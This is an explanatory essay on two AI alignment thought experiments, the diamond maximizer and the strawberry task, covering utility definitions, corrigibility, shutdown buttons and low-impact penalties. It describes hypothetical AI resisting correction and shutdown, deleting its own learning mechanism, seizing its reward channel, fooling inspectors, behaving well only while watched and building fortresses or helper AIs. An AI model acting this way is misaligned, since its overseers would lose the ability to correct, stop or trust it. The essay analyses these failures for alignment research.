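# The Diamond Maximizer and the Strawberry Task as Test Problems for AI Alignment

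## The two tasks and the terms needed to discuss them

The diamond maximizer and the strawberry task are two thought experiments in AI alignment, the study of how to make an artificial intelligence pursue the aims its designers intend. The diamond maximizer is an agent that makes as much diamond as it physically can. In the strawberry task, a very capable AI must put two strawberries, identical down to the cellular but not the molecular level, on a plate and then do nothing else. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), posed both, and his colleague Nate Soares later restated them.

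Yudkowsky chose diamonds and strawberries as targets because they raise no deep moral question, rather than for any practical use. Any remaining difficulty would therefore have to come from something other than ethics.

### Who posed the tasks, and when

In *Diamond maximizer*, a page on the online encyclopedia project Arbital, Yudkowsky (2015) asked for a description of a computer program that would create an immense amount of diamond if run on an impossibly large computer. He chose diamond because physics defines it precisely by how carbon atoms bond. Soares (2015), in the MIRI technical report *The Value Learning Problem*, used the goal "produce diamond" to illustrate how an AI could lose track of what its training examples referred to. De Blanc (2011) had already raised this worry, without using diamonds as the test case, in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, which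 describes agents whose goals stop making sense when they replace their picture of the world.

The strawberry task developed in stages. In March 2016, Yudkowsky (2016) listed research problems in *Open subproblems in aligning a Task-based AGI* for an artificial general intelligence (AGI, a system competent across most domains) that carries out limited jobs for its users. His sample job was to paint all cars pink without turning everything within the AI's reach into pink-painted cars. A strawberry appears in his *Goal-concept identification*, last edited in April 2016, where the request is "give me a strawberry, and not a fake plastic strawberry either". By September, he had written a version in *Look where I'm pointing, not at my finger* with a strawberry on a pedestal in front of the AI's webcam. A person could complete that version by buying a strawberry at a supermarket.

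Yudkowsky described the task of putting two strawberries, identical at the cellular level, on a plate in a 2018 podcast with the neuroscientist and author Sam Harris. MIRI's transcript is titled *AI: Racing Toward the Brink*. No supermarket sells such strawberries, and Yudkowsky wanted a task that would force an AI to invent new biotechnology but was clearly physically possible. In that version, the AI had to complete the task without destroying the universe. The stricter condition, "and then do nothing else", comes from a 2022 essay in which Soares credited the problem to Yudkowsky and explained what he thought each part showed. In a follow-up dated 12 July 2022, *On how various plans miss the hard bits of the alignment challenge*, Soares (2022) compared the two tasks and judged the diamond task easier, partly because "diamond" is a much simpler concept than "strawberry" or "cellularly identical".

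The best-known attempt at a constructive answer is *A shot at the diamond-alignment problem*, from October 2022, by Alex Turner, then a postdoctoral researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI). It builds on a theory Turner had developed with Quintin Pope, in which values are learned influences on decisions ("shards") that become active in particular contexts (described in a CHAI notice that month, *The Shard Theory of Human Values*, 2022). *A shot at the diamond-alignment problem* applies this theory to an AI and describes a scenario in which fairly ordinary training produces a machine that cares about diamonds. Turner's target is lower than Yudkowsky's, since he requires only that the AI make a great many diamonds. In a note he added that December, he called a true single-quantity maximizer "extremely hard and anti-natural". "Diamond alignment" therefore covers two different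 goals, and a solution to Turner's would not automatically be a solution to Yudkowsky's.

The paperclip maximizer is a similar thought experiment, but it makes close to the opposite point. Yudkowsky, who believes he was the first to use the example, told Harris in MIRI's transcript that he had been imagining an AI whose goal came out more or less at random because its makers did not know how to give it the one they intended. Paperclips stand for whatever worthless thing such an AI might end up making. In the diamond problem, the makers want diamond, so an AI that fills its surroundings with diamond counts as a success, even if it kills everyone along the way.

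### Goals and world models

A utility function is a rule that gives every possible outcome a number, which the agent tries to make as high as it can. For a diamond maximizer the number measures, roughly, how much diamond exists and for how long. An agent seldom knows for certain what its actions will lead to, so in the standard theory it weights each outcome's number by the probability of that outcome and picks the action with the highest total:

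EU(a) = Σ P(o | a) × U(o)

Here a is an action, the sum runs over the possible outcomes o, and U(o) is the number that the utility function assigns to o. Suppose utility is kilograms of diamond. If the agent is offered either a guaranteed 10 kilograms or a one-in-three chance of 60, it takes the gamble, because one third of 60 is 20. The calculation doesn't involve any judgment about whether diamond is worth having. Yudkowsky made the same point to Harris when he said that a machine that keeps working out which policy leads to the most paperclips, and follows it, is already a paperclip maximizer, without also needing to believe that paperclips are good.

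The probabilities in the formula come from the agent's world model, the internal representation it uses to predict what will happen. Soares imagines a system that takes in a large amount of data, builds a causal model of its universe, uses the model to work out what each action would bring about, and acts to get the outcome it rates highest. The kinds of things a world model contains, such as atoms, quarks or everyday objects, make up its ontology. De Blanc uses "model" and "ontology" interchangeably. A rule about carbon atoms can't produce a number unless something in the model counts as a carbon atom.

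In older thought experiments, a programmer could look inside the AI's world model and find the atoms. Nobody writes a neural network's world model by hand. Turner uses "world model" to mean the predictive machinery and concepts that his imagined AI acquires by learning to predict its data.

### Why the targets are so simple

Complexity of value is the thesis that human values cannot be written down as a short, simple rule. Soares also claims that these values are fragile. If a formal goal gets a single dimension wrong, for example by including too little respect for freedom, the result could lose nearly everything that people care about. He assumes the complexity thesis in his report without arguing for it at length, but he gives examples that support it.

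One of them concerns Bill Hibbard's 2001 proposal to train a simple system to recognize positive human emotions from faces, voices and body language, and then build an intelligent system that acts to bring about as many of those emotions as possible. Soares objects that the easiest way to get a very high count is to manufacture huge numbers of small animatronic figures that set off the recognizer. The goal does not specify the size or moral worth of whatever is smiling, so the system can set both to any value that raises the count. Patching does not help much, because each patch closes one route and leaves the system still maximizing the count. If the designers insist on real humans, the system can drug them, and if they forbid drugs, it can stimulate the pleasure centers of the brain directly. Hibbard has since acknowledged the flaw.

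Diamond is a useful test case because it mostly avoids this kind of failure. The designers have no further wishes about size or moral worth for the optimizer to violate, and the extreme outcome is the one they asked for. Yudkowsky argues in *Diamond maximizer* that if the problem is still extremely hard, the complexity of human values cannot be the only reason alignment is hard. The inference is sound, but it leaves open how much of the total difficulty remains after the simplification. Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, commented under the page that he was skeptical that making diamonds was much easier than what people really care about.

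### Accepting correction

Corrigibility is an AI's disposition to accept correction and shutdown by its operators. In MIRI's transcript, Harris paraphrases this as people being able to tell the machine that this is not what they meant and have it come back. Yudkowsky replies, borrowing a line from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, that a robot cannot bring the coffee if it is dead, so a sufficiently intelligent robot whose only goal is to bring coffee has a reason to stop people from switching it off.

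*The Value Learning Problem* gives an example of the same reasoning applied to correction. A system learns what to value from labeled examples and currently rates a world full of smiling animatronics very highly. It correctly predicts that further training examples would lower that rating and lead it to build fewer animatronics. It can also delete its own learning mechanism. It does so because its current ratings favor the future with more animatronics, not because of a misunderstanding or hostility toward its operators. Soares knew of some preliminary work on designing agents that would not behave this way, but no complete proposal.

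The diamond maximizer does not have to be corrigible, since nobody plans to stop it, but the strawberry task does seem to require corrigibility or something close to it, because the AI has to stop after finishing.

### Reward, and the gap between knowing and pursuing

In reinforcement learning, a system acts, a reward signal scores the result, and the training procedure adjusts the system to make high-scoring kinds of action more likely. In Turner's story, a robot gets reward when it goes near a diamond. Each update strengthens whatever in the network led the robot to approach the diamond and weakens whatever led it elsewhere. CHAI gives a human example from shard theory, in which a friend's smile triggers the brain's reward center and strengthens the thoughts that came before it, such as the decision to tell a joke.

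Reward, which is easy to confuse with utility, is a signal that changes an agent during training. A utility function ranks states of the world for an agent that already has a goal. A robot that has received reward near diamonds might end up caring about diamonds, shiny objects, or the reward signal itself. Soares warned in 2015 that if a sufficiently intelligent system wants the reward signal, it will behave as intended only until it can seize control of the channel that delivers it.

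Both tasks depend on the distinction between an AI that knows what people want and an AI that pursues it. Knowledge of what people want is part of the AI's world model, so it affects the AI's predictions. It affects the AI's goals only if something in the design or training connects that knowledge to those goals. Soares uses contraception as an example. People have worked out that natural selection "intended" sex for reproduction, but they do not conclude that they should give up birth control.

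Yudkowsky offered Harris an imaginary case. Suppose a visitor from another dimension promised humanity a million dollars' worth of resources for every paperclip it made. People would become extremely good at making paperclips, doing the research and keeping the farms running, without ever coming to care about paperclips for their own sake. Yudkowsky claims that an agent that did care about them for their own sake could be just as competent. This is the orthogonality thesis, the claim that an arbitrarily powerful intelligence with no defect in its thinking can pursue almost any feasible goal.

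The thesis is about which minds are possible. It rules out the assumption that an AI smart enough to understand a request will want to carry it out for that reason alone. An AI could describe a diamond perfectly, or explain exactly what its operators mean by two identical strawberries, and still be working toward something else. The thesis does not imply that every mind keeps its goals as it gets smarter, and Yudkowsky said in the same conversation that humans probably would not keep theirs. How often a given training method would produce a mind that understands its makers and ignores them is an empirical question that no definition of intelligence can settle.

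Soares wrote in July 2022 that an AGI that predictably maximized diamond would be an enormous advance, and that one that predictably told its operators the truth would be a similar advance. In either case, the advance would be learning how to make a powerful AI pursue "any one thing of our choosing". Diamonds and strawberries are deliberately undemanding choices of that one thing, and both tasks test whether we could do this with a very capable AI.

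## The diamond maximizer: its definition and what it assumes away

Yudkowsky builds his definition of diamond up from nuclear physics. A carbon atom is any nucleus of six protons and any number of neutrons that the strong force holds together. The amount of diamond is the number of carbon atoms with covalent bonds, in which atoms share electrons, to exactly four other carbon atoms. The utility of a whole history of the universe is the total Minkowskian interval that carbon atoms spend in that condition. For an object moving through space and time, this interval is its proper time, the time that a clock travelling with it would record. In symbols:

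U(h) = Σᵢ ∫ bᵢ(τ) dτ

Here h is a history of the universe, the sum runs over every carbon atom i, and τ is that atom's proper time. The term bᵢ(τ) equals 1 while the atom is bonded to exactly four other carbon atoms and 0 otherwise.

A one-carat stone weighs 0.2 grams. Twelve grams of carbon contain about 6 × 10²³ atoms, so the stone contains about 10²² and adds about 10²² atom-years to the score each year it exists. Two such stones lasting six months each would add the same amount. Because the formula multiplies quantity by duration, it rewards patience. An agent that spends its first thousand years building factories and making no diamond loses almost nothing if the diamond it makes afterwards lasts for billions of years.

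The definition uses proper time because observers in relative motion disagree about how long a diamond lasts, but they all agree on what a clock attached to it would show. A diamond flying past the Earth at 87 percent of the speed of light ages about six months in one Earth year, so it counts for about half as much as a diamond at rest on Earth.

The formula has no end date, so if diamond could last forever, two very different plans might both score infinity, and the agent would have no basis for choosing between them. The agent sketched in Arbital's *Ontology identification problem* adds up diamond only over a finite time horizon, which keeps the totals finite.

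### Does anything other than diamond score highest?

Arbital's *Unforeseen maximum* describes a failure to look for in a definition like this. A programmer compares the options that come to mind, sees that the highest-scoring one is also a good outcome, and builds an agent to maximize the score. The agent searches a wider set of options and finds a higher-scoring one that the programmer would not have wanted. In 2009 the AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed that an AI should maximize its gain in compressing its sensory data, and he expected this to lead to science and art. Yudkowsky replied in the question period that the agent would score higher by building devices that encrypt long runs of ones and zeros and then reveal the key. The data would look random until the agent received the key, then compress to almost nothing.

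An oddity in the definition of diamond is therefore dangerous only if it lets something else outscore diamond.

Atoms on the surface of a stone have fewer than four carbon neighbours, so they don't count. If the one-carat stone is a cube nearly 4 millimetres across, roughly 10¹⁵ of its atoms are on the surface, or about one in seven million. In a cube 5 nanometres across, about one atom in ten is on the surface. The rule therefore gives the agent a mild preference for large crystals over diamond dust, which few people would mind.

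Lonsdaleite, or hexagonal diamond, fully satisfies the definition because every interior atom has four carbon neighbours, though its layers stack differently from those in ordinary diamond. Even neopentane, a gas at room temperature, earns some credit. Its molecule has a central carbon atom attached to four others, each of which holds three hydrogen atoms. Only the central atom satisfies the definition, so about 1.2 grams of the gas scores as much as a one-carat diamond.

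Neopentane is a false positive, but making it can't maximize the score. Each carbon atom can add at most one second to the score per second of its own time, and the atoms in a large diamond average within one part in seven million of that limit. In neopentane, only one of every five carbon atoms counts. An agent with a limited supply of carbon would therefore score about five times higher by making diamond, and the same holds if it makes more carbon by nuclear fusion.

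Lonsdaleite ties with diamond at the ceiling, and so would a disordered, glassy carbon in which nearly every atom had four carbon neighbours. The agent would make whichever of these was easiest to produce in bulk. If that were the glassy carbon, the agent would fill the universe with a material that a jeweller would not call diamond. This seems the most likely way for the definition to pick out the wrong material, but the error is small, and a further condition on the crystal structure would fix it.

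Early versions of both Arbital pages contained a much larger error, requiring three carbon neighbours instead of four. Malcolm Ocean, a reader, asked under Yudkowsky's page, "Shouldn't this be four?", and both pages now require four. In graphite, the soft material in pencils, each atom has exactly three carbon neighbours. The table gives the yearly score, in atom-years, for 0.2 grams of carbon in each form under the two wordings.

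| Form of carbon | "Exactly four" | "Exactly three" |
|---|---|---|
| Diamond | 10²² | at most about 10¹⁵ (surface atoms) |
| Lonsdaleite | 10²² | at most about 10¹⁵ (surface atoms) |
| Neopentane | 2 × 10²¹ | 0 |
| Graphite | almost 0 | 10²² |

The earlier wording was precise but wrong, and an agent built to it would have had good reason to turn the world's diamonds into graphite. Diamond is appealing as a test case in large part because anyone with a chemistry textbook could catch this mistake, while no comparable textbook exists for human values.

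Yudkowsky leaves it to the reader to define exactly when two atoms are "bound" and how to count a quantum system that is only partly in a bound state. He writes that "any crisp definition will do", provided we are confident that we would recognize its maximum as diamond. The definition therefore avoids unforeseen maximums only if whoever completes it has checked for them. For example, a rule based only on the distance between nuclei would be crisp, but it would also reward carbon squeezed into the right spacing without any shared electrons.

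### The problems the setup avoids

Yudkowsky expects a precise target to remove several difficulties, including unforeseen maximums and edge instantiation. Edge instantiation is a more specific form of unforeseen maximum, in which the highest-scoring solution tends to lie at an extreme that looks bizarre to the people who wrote the goal, as with the animatronic smiles in Hibbard's proposal. Arbital's *Edge instantiation* lists complexity of value as a premise of the problem, so a goal as simple as diamond should avoid it.

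The setup also removes the need to convey complex values to the agent, because diamond can be defined in a few lines. Arbital compares trying to capture complex values in a simple formula to looking for a 1,000-byte program that approximately reproduces the text of *Hamlet*.

### The problems it keeps

The computer that runs the full diamond maximizer is impossibly large, but it is still a physical object in the world it acts on, and most of the remaining problems come from this. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an informal survey of the obstacles facing agents of this kind, points out that they must rely on models small enough to fit inside the world being modelled and must reason about themselves as physical systems whose parts can change.

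An agent that can rewrite its own code must be reflectively stable, meaning that its successor still pursues diamond. The agent could check this by simulating the successor exactly, but *unbounded analysis*, an article on the method behind such thought experiments, rejects this solution. The agent would have to be larger than anything it simulated, so each generation would be weaker than the last.

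*Subagents.* The same worry applies to separate machines the agent builds, such as probes sent to mine distant asteroids. They have to make diamond too, and they must not start competing with the agent.

*The anvil problem.* Suppose an agent models the world only as a source of inputs that respond to its outputs. It cannot represent its own destruction, so it may drop an anvil on its own computer. *The Problem with AIXI* discusses a remedy from Marcus Hutter, who devised the idealized agent AIXI. A human trainer lowers the agent's reward as it begins to lift the anvil, and the agent learns to avoid anvils. This protects it only against the dangers the trainer thinks of. The remedy also relies on a reward signal, whereas a true diamond maximizer cares about carbon rather than reward.

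*Naturalized induction* is the problem of how an agent inside the world should form beliefs about that world. The tutorial *ontology identification* explains that even a complete list of atoms and their positions would not identify where in the universe the agent is, or how the behaviour of atoms translates into readings from its camera. A commenter under *solomonoff cartesianism* questioned whether an agent ever needs to manage without a fixed boundary around its senses, since its designers could install a preprocessor that turns all sensor data into a standard digital format. That would define the agent's inputs, but it wouldn't tell the agent what to expect if something crushed the preprocessor.

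In a Newcomblike problem, another party has predicted the agent's choice and acted on the prediction. In the original puzzle, a predictor puts a million dollars in a closed box only if it predicts that the player will not take a second, smaller prize. A diamond maximizer could face such choices when it deals with agents that can model it well, or when it tries to cooperate with other diamond maximizers. Yudkowsky thinks it would need a logical decision theory, which treats a choice as the result of a computation that others may also be running.

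An agent has logical uncertainty when it is unsure of something that follows from what it already knows, such as a remote digit of pi it hasn't calculated. A vast computer removes most of this uncertainty but not all of it, since two machines of equal size can't both simulate each other in full. In a comment on Yudkowsky's page, Christiano suggested that it might be easier to imagine a world full of hypercomputers, which are imaginary machines that can do calculations no ordinary computer could ever finish. These hypercomputers could answer questions about their own behaviour, with some randomness in the answers. His version would keep the difficulties of self-reference and drop the limits on computation.

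### The unreflective diamond maximizer

Yudkowsky's simplified version, the unreflective diamond maximizer, runs on a "Cartesian" hypercomputer that is separate from the agent's environment. The name refers to Descartes, who held that the mind is separate from matter. Only sensory information and motor commands pass between the agent and its environment, which contains no similar agents and no Newcomblike problems.

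These changes remove most of the list. The agent can't drop an anvil on its own computer, because nothing in the world can touch it, and it can't reach its own code to rewrite it. It needs no special decision theory, because nobody is predicting it, and it can finish any calculation that matters. Yudkowsky considers it plausible that the main remaining difficulty is ontology identification, the problem of tying the goal to the right things in the agent's world model.

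*Unbounded analysis* considers, under nearly the same conditions, an agent whose goal is to maximize a reward signal arriving through its senses. A known short program for that agent should behave superintelligently, given enough computing power. Nobody knows how to write the program if the goal is instead to maximize diamond in the outside world. The two agents differ in what their goals refer to, so the unsolved part should be how to make a goal refer to something in the outside world.

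This is convincing as far as it goes, but assuming the other problems away leaves slightly more than one problem. Even behind its barrier, the agent has to relate its camera feed to the atoms outside, which is part of naturalized induction. Arbital's worked example removes most of that difficulty by stipulating that the agent already knows a simple rule for deriving its sensory data from each possible universe, but a designer would have to supply that rule.

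### Why grant unlimited computing power

Researchers assume an unlimited computer, which they do not expect anyone to build, to separate a shortage of computing power from a lack of understanding. The standard illustration is chess. In an 1836 essay, Edgar Allan Poe examined the Mechanical Turk, a supposed chess-playing automaton, and correctly concluded that a person was hiding inside. He also argued that no machine could play chess, because each step of a calculation follows necessarily from the one before, while a chess position does not determine the next move.

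In 1950 Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, described a program that would play chess perfectly by searching every legal continuation of the game. The search is finite because a game is drawn after 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move. No real computer could complete it, and 47 years passed before IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov. Getting there took further ideas, such as alpha-beta pruning, which skips lines of play that cannot change the result. But Shannon understood, as Poe had not, what kind of work a chess program had to do.

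*Unbounded analysis* draws the general lesson that someone who can't solve a problem with infinite computing power can't solve it with less. Trying to write the program, even one that could never run, exposes gaps that notation can hide. For example, a philosopher might write a formula for an ideal chess player in which one symbol stands for "the goodness of a move". The formula would look complete until a programmer tried to write the part that computes goodness. The diamond maximizer's utility function has the same gap, because nobody has said how to compute the symbol bᵢ from an arbitrary world model.

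The method has drawbacks, which the article acknowledges. Nobody can run the code, so mistakes that a test would reveal may go unnoticed. Results may not carry over to realistic systems. A researcher can also simplify away the part of the problem that was confusing, for example by assuming that an agent can simulate its successors exactly.

### Turner's objection

Turner thinks assuming unlimited computation is more harmful than that. In an exchange with Soares after his October 2022 essay, he argued that it encourages researchers to think in terms of exhaustive search, in which an agent considers every possible plan, grades each one and carries out the highest-graded one. He called this "a subtle but serious trap" because he believes agents designed this way are nearly impossible to align.

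His reason is that a search over all plans tends to select plans whose grades are mistakenly high. Suppose every plan would produce the same amount of diamond, and the agent's estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of one kilogram. The top-rated plan out of 100 will be overrated by about 2.5 kilograms on average, and the top-rated out of a million by about 4.9. Statisticians call this the optimizer's curse. Exhaustive search does worse than random error would suggest, because the set of all plans includes those that happen to fool the grader completely.

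The ideal diamond maximizer has no separate grader to fool, because its utility function counts the diamond itself. But somebody still has to connect that count to the agent's world model, and if the connection is slightly off, exhaustive search is the procedure most likely to find the flaw.

Soares made MIRI's case in the post that Turner was answering. He described the challenge as building an AI that definitely optimizes one simple thing. He argued that researchers who could do this, even in an unrealistic model with implausible amounts of computation, would have learned something significant about how to aim cognition at targets in general. He did not think they would learn this from a training recipe that happened to yield some diamond.

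Turner replied with an analogy from computer vision. Using deep learning is good advice, even though it doesn't explain how to write good visual features by hand and the people who follow it don't know in advance how the network will work inside. The systems it produces see better than earlier hand-designed ones.

Chess and vision suggest different conclusions about the value of assuming an unlimited computer. Shannon's impossible program resembled Deep Blue, the machine that eventually won, because both searched a tree of moves. Vision researchers, however, built working systems without first writing down an ideal solution. If AI alignment turns out to be like vision, assuming an unlimited computer may have directed attention to a kind of agent that nobody will build. But the vision analogy also has a weakness. Engineers can test a vision system on labeled pictures and discard it if it fails.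 A very capable AI's goals are harder to check this way, because it may behave the same in training whether it cares about diamond or about something that merely accompanied diamond there. Soares demands an AI that *definitely* optimizes its target, which requires some assurance beyond good behaviour in training, and Turner's analogy does not provide it.

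## The strawberry task: what each clause tests

Unlike the diamond maximizer, an AI given the strawberry task has to stop once two strawberries are on a plate, and getting a very capable AI to stop is a large part of the difficulty. Soares's *A central AI alignment problem* (2022) explains what each part of the task tests. Copying a strawberry at the cellular level requires a capable AI. If the AI makes strawberries rather than something else, its operators have shown that they can direct it. If it then does nothing else, it either is corrigible or understands very well what people mean by inaction.

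The clauses of the strawberry task test alignment only in combination. A rock meets the requirement to do nothing else, and a greengrocer can put two ordinary strawberries on a plate. The hard part is building one system that can invent new biotechnology and will also leave everything else alone.

### Identical cells, but not identical molecules

Ordinary cloning does not meet Yudkowsky's condition. Growers already clone strawberry plants from runners, yet even two fruits from the same plant differ in shape and in the number and arrangement of their cells. Yudkowsky did not define "identical" precisely, but in a 2023 interview he suggested that the two strawberries should look the same under an ordinary optical microscope, though perhaps not under a scanning electron microscope. By that standard, the cells must match, but their contents may differ in fine detail.

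Yudkowsky wanted a task that was clearly physically possible, and a molecular version might not be. A 20-gram strawberry contains about 18 grams of water, or 6 × 10²³ molecules. In liquid water at room temperature, a molecule typically drifts several nanometres in a nanosecond, more than ten times its own width. Even if an AI could put every molecule of two strawberries in matching positions, the match would vanish almost at once. The same fruit has far fewer cells, tens of millions if they measure about a tenth of a millimetre across. Their walls hold them in place, so the laws of physics wouldn't explain an AI's failure at the cellular version.

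A commenter under Soares's essay found the strawberry task confusing and proposed a plainer one, the "Wozniak test", in which a simple robot enters an unfamiliar home and makes coffee with whatever it finds there. Anyone could check whether it had affected anything outside the house. Another participant replied that the robot would need far less intelligence, and that a person could even steer it by remote control. This seems right, since a robot that can only make coffee is safe mainly because of what it can't do, whereas the strawberry task should be hard enough to rule out that explanation.

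Cellular copying is less certain to guarantee this. One critic sketched a route that would take more patience than genius. Researchers would obtain genetically identical ovules and grow them into fruit away from the parent plant. They would strip the strawberry genome to a minimum and engineer the cells to divide only in response to a trigger such as light. Then they would debug the process until it gave the same result every time. The critic guessed that a thousand people might need a hundred years, mostly to learn millions of small facts about strawberries. Another reader doubted the plan because tiny differences between growing cells would compound. The critic agreed that the process would need constant measurement and fine correction, but still thought it was a huge engineering job that didn't depend on any single missing insight.

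If that estimate is anywhere near right, two matching strawberries would not by themselves prove that anyone had aligned a powerful AI, because a large institute with many narrow tools might have made them. The result is therefore weaker evidence of the AI's capability, although a deadline would largely fix that. The critic's plan would take 100,000 person-years, and an AI that finished it in one year would have to be very capable, even if the work was tedious.

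### Strawberries and not something else

The second part of the task concerns direction, which Soares describes as pointing a capable AGI at an objective the operators choose. Most obviously, the AI could fail by making something other than strawberries. Less obviously, it could make whatever satisfies the inspectors, such as two objects that look like matching strawberries through a microscope, or a microscope that displays the same picture twice. Inspectors today would probably catch either trick, but they would have a harder time if the AI understood biology and microscopes much better than they did.

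Making the strawberries doesn't prove that the AI has the intended goal. An AI that wanted something else might make them because its operators were watching and would reward it with more freedom. The last clause helps detect this, because such an AI would still have its own goal to pursue once the strawberries were on the plate. But it could also pass this test by doing nothing while it waited for a better opportunity.

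Soares illustrates the problem with a fictional company called OpenMind. Its staff use video games and simulations to train an AI to pursue objectives described in English. They train it to let certain characters remove it from a game, and not to strip-mine the landscape in *Minecraft*. It answers moral questions as well as any others, and the staff conclude that alignment was easy. Soares predicts that when the AI's abilities start to generalize far beyond its training, an event he calls the sharp left turn, its skills will carry over but these restraints will not. That prediction is contested, but it explains why he would not accept good behaviour on familiar jobs as a substitute for the strawberry task, in which the AI must work far outside anything it has practised.

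### Why a small goal does not limit effort

Asking for only two strawberries does not limit the effort an AI puts into the task. Soares (2017) explained why in *Ensuring Smarter-than-human Intelligence Has a Positive Outcome*, a talk at Google, using the scene in *Fantasia* in which Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron. The broom's score has a fixed maximum, so extra water has no value in itself. But the broom maximizes its *expected* score, and it can never be completely certain that the cauldron is full. If it puts the probability at 99.9 percent and has resources to spare, it will use them to raise that probability, perhaps by fetching more water in case of a leak.

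The same reasoning applies to the strawberries. Let utility be 1 if the two strawberries are on the plate and 0 if they are not. The expected utility of an action a is then simply the probability of success:

EU(a) = 1 × P(success | a) + 0 × P(failure | a) = P(success | a)

Suppose the AI has a plan with a 0.999 chance of success, and each extra round of inspection finds and repairs nine-tenths of the remaining faults. One round raises the chance to 0.9999 and three rounds raise it to 0.999999, a total gain of 0.000999. Most people would stop well before three rounds because they have other things to do with their time. This agent has no other use for its time, or for anything else, so it prefers any plan with a higher chance of success, however small the difference. It would therefore also want three more rounds, which would bring the chance to 0.999999999.

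Yudkowsky's examples in MIRI's transcript follow from this. To bring the probability of success as close to 1 as possible, the AI could build giant fortresses around the strawberries, create other superintelligences to help, or prevent anyone from shutting it down. If there is a 1 percent chance that the operators switch the AI off before it finishes, its chance of success falls from 0.999 to 0.99 × 0.999, or about 0.989. Blocking the switch therefore adds almost 0.01, ten times as much as three rounds of inspection, even though the calculation includes no term for the AI's own survival.

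Capping the utility function does not help, because this one is already capped at 1. Penalizing effort works better, at least in a toy example. If each inspection carries a penalty of 0.0001, the first is worth doing because it adds 0.0009, and the second is not, because it adds only 0.00009. But the designers then have to set a penalty for everything. If they penalize electricity use and forget land, the AI will use land freely. Soares quotes Stuart Russell's more general point that a system optimizing some variables will often push the ones its objective leaves out to extreme values.

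Another idea is to have the AI accept any plan with at least a 0.999 chance of success. A plan with a fortress also meets that threshold, and the rule gives the AI no reason to prefer a plan without one.

Jessica Taylor (2016), then a researcher at MIRI, proposed a more careful rule in *Quantilizers*. The agent starts from a distribution of ordinary plans, such as those a human team might follow, ranks them, and picks at random from the best 1 percent. If a disastrous plan had a one-in-a-million chance under the original distribution, its chance is now at most one in ten thousand. But far fewer than 1 percent of ordinary human plans end with two strawberries identical cell for cell, so the designers would have to use a much smaller top fraction, which weakens the protection proportionally. If the agent picked from only the best millionth of plans, the limit would no longer rule out choosing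 the disastrous plan every time.

### What "nothing else" could mean

The last clause is impossible to satisfy if read literally. The atoms in the strawberries have to come from somewhere, and even research the AI does entirely in simulation uses energy, as the commenter who preferred the coffee test pointed out under Soares's essay. The participant who defended the task answered that Yudkowsky mainly meant that the AI should not steer the large-scale state of the world. People could put plenty of supplies in a room, or in a football stadium if necessary, and have the AI work there.

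That answer gives one usable reading among several. They differ in what they would exclude.

| Meaning of "nothing else" | What it excludes | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| No physical effect apart from the strawberries | All use of energy and materials | The AI cannot do the task |
| No action once the strawberries are on the plate | Standing guard over the plate | The AI can build anything it likes beforehand |
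| No large effect outside the work area | Fortresses across the countryside | Someone must define "large" |
| Nothing that the operators would object to | Most of what people fear | The AI must know a great deal about what people want |

The stadium improves on the literal reading, but effects can still cross its boundary. The operators will leave knowing that living tissue can be built cell by cell, which could change medicine and farming more than a fortress would. Most people would say that the AI had still done nothing else, because they hold the operators responsible for how they use the discovery. They would no longer say so if the AI had nudged the operators towards a particular use. The difference depends on how influence works between people, and no simple physical quantity measures it.

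This looks like a flaw in the task's design, because Yudkowsky chose strawberries to keep human values out of the problem, and "nothing else" seems to bring some of them back in. Soares acknowledges this when he says that an AI might pass by being "really well aligned to a delicate human intuitive notion of inaction". His other route, corrigibility, is supposed to depend less on human values. If people can reliably stop and correct the AI, it doesn't need to know in advance everything they would object to.

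Corrigibility has proved hard to specify too. In his 2017 talk, Soares considered giving the enchanted broom a suspend button that, when pressed, changes its goal from filling the cauldron to being suspended. The first difficulty is that the broom could suspend itself while a second agent it had built kept filling the cauldron. An AI could likewise do nothing else itself while its helpers did a great deal.

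If the designers close the loophole, the broom has a strong incentive to control whether anyone presses the button. It will try to get the button pressed if suspension is easier than filling the cauldron, and try to prevent that otherwise. Soares wanted a design that met three conditions: an operator can switch between the two goals, the system has no incentive to control which one is active, and it has an incentive to keep its ordinary work from breaking the switch. One approach adjusts the scores so that the system expects the same utility whether or not someone presses the button. This meets the second condition but fails the third, because the system behaves as though the probability of a press were zero. It won't tamper with the button, but it will approve an update that deletes the button's code as useless. In 2017 Soares knew of no design that met all three conditions.

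Some readers of his 2022 essay questioned whether corrigibility was the right target. One called it ill-defined even as an informal idea and preferred to have the AI learn its user's preferences directly, which the commenter considered easier than corrigibility but MIRI considered harder. Another argued that corrigibility could reinforce itself, because an AI that accepts correction can help its operators make it accept correction more reliably. Both arguments concern systems that nobody has built, and the discussion did not settle them.

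### Attempts to measure low impact

Researchers have also tried to define the clause mathematically, by penalizing an agent for its effect on the world. Stuart Armstrong and Benjamin Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, set out a general form:

U = u − μR

Here u is the utility from the task, R measures the AI's impact and μ sets how heavily the impact counts. One way to compute R is to compare many variables between the world where the operators switch the AI on and the world where they never do. If the two worlds are nearly the same, the impact is low.

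In the strawberry task, the two worlds cannot stay nearly the same, because in one of them people have seen a new kind of biotechnology. Armstrong and Levinstein discuss ways to exempt an effect the designers want. The exemption would have to cover the strawberries and, presumably, the operators' natural reaction to them, but not everything the AI might do through the operators. If the exemption is too narrow, the AI has a reason to hide its success or cancel the consequences. For example, it might make the strawberries and then persuade everyone that they were a hoax, so that history returned to its expected course.

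Victoria Krakovna, Laurent Orseau, Ramana Kumar and colleagues (2018) studied this kind of cancelling out in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*. Their measure penalizes an agent for making states of the world harder to reach. For a current state x and a baseline state b, which is what would have followed from inaction, the penalty is an average over possible states s:

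D(x, b) = average over s of max(0, R(b, s) − R(x, s))

R(x, s) runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when the agent can get from x to s more easily. An agent that breaks a vase is penalized because it can no longer reach any state with the vase intact. The baseline moves forward at each step, so the agent compares its next action with doing nothing from that moment on, rather than with never having acted. This discourages it from undoing the intended results of its own work.

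This measure works in small grid worlds with a few objects. In the strawberry task, the designers would first have to choose which states count, since almost any physical process is irreversible in some detail. The measure also penalizes only lost options, so a fortress that the AI could later dismantle would add little to the penalty. A more capable AI can reverse more of what it does, so the penalty tends to weaken as the AI becomes more powerful, which is the opposite of what the task needs.

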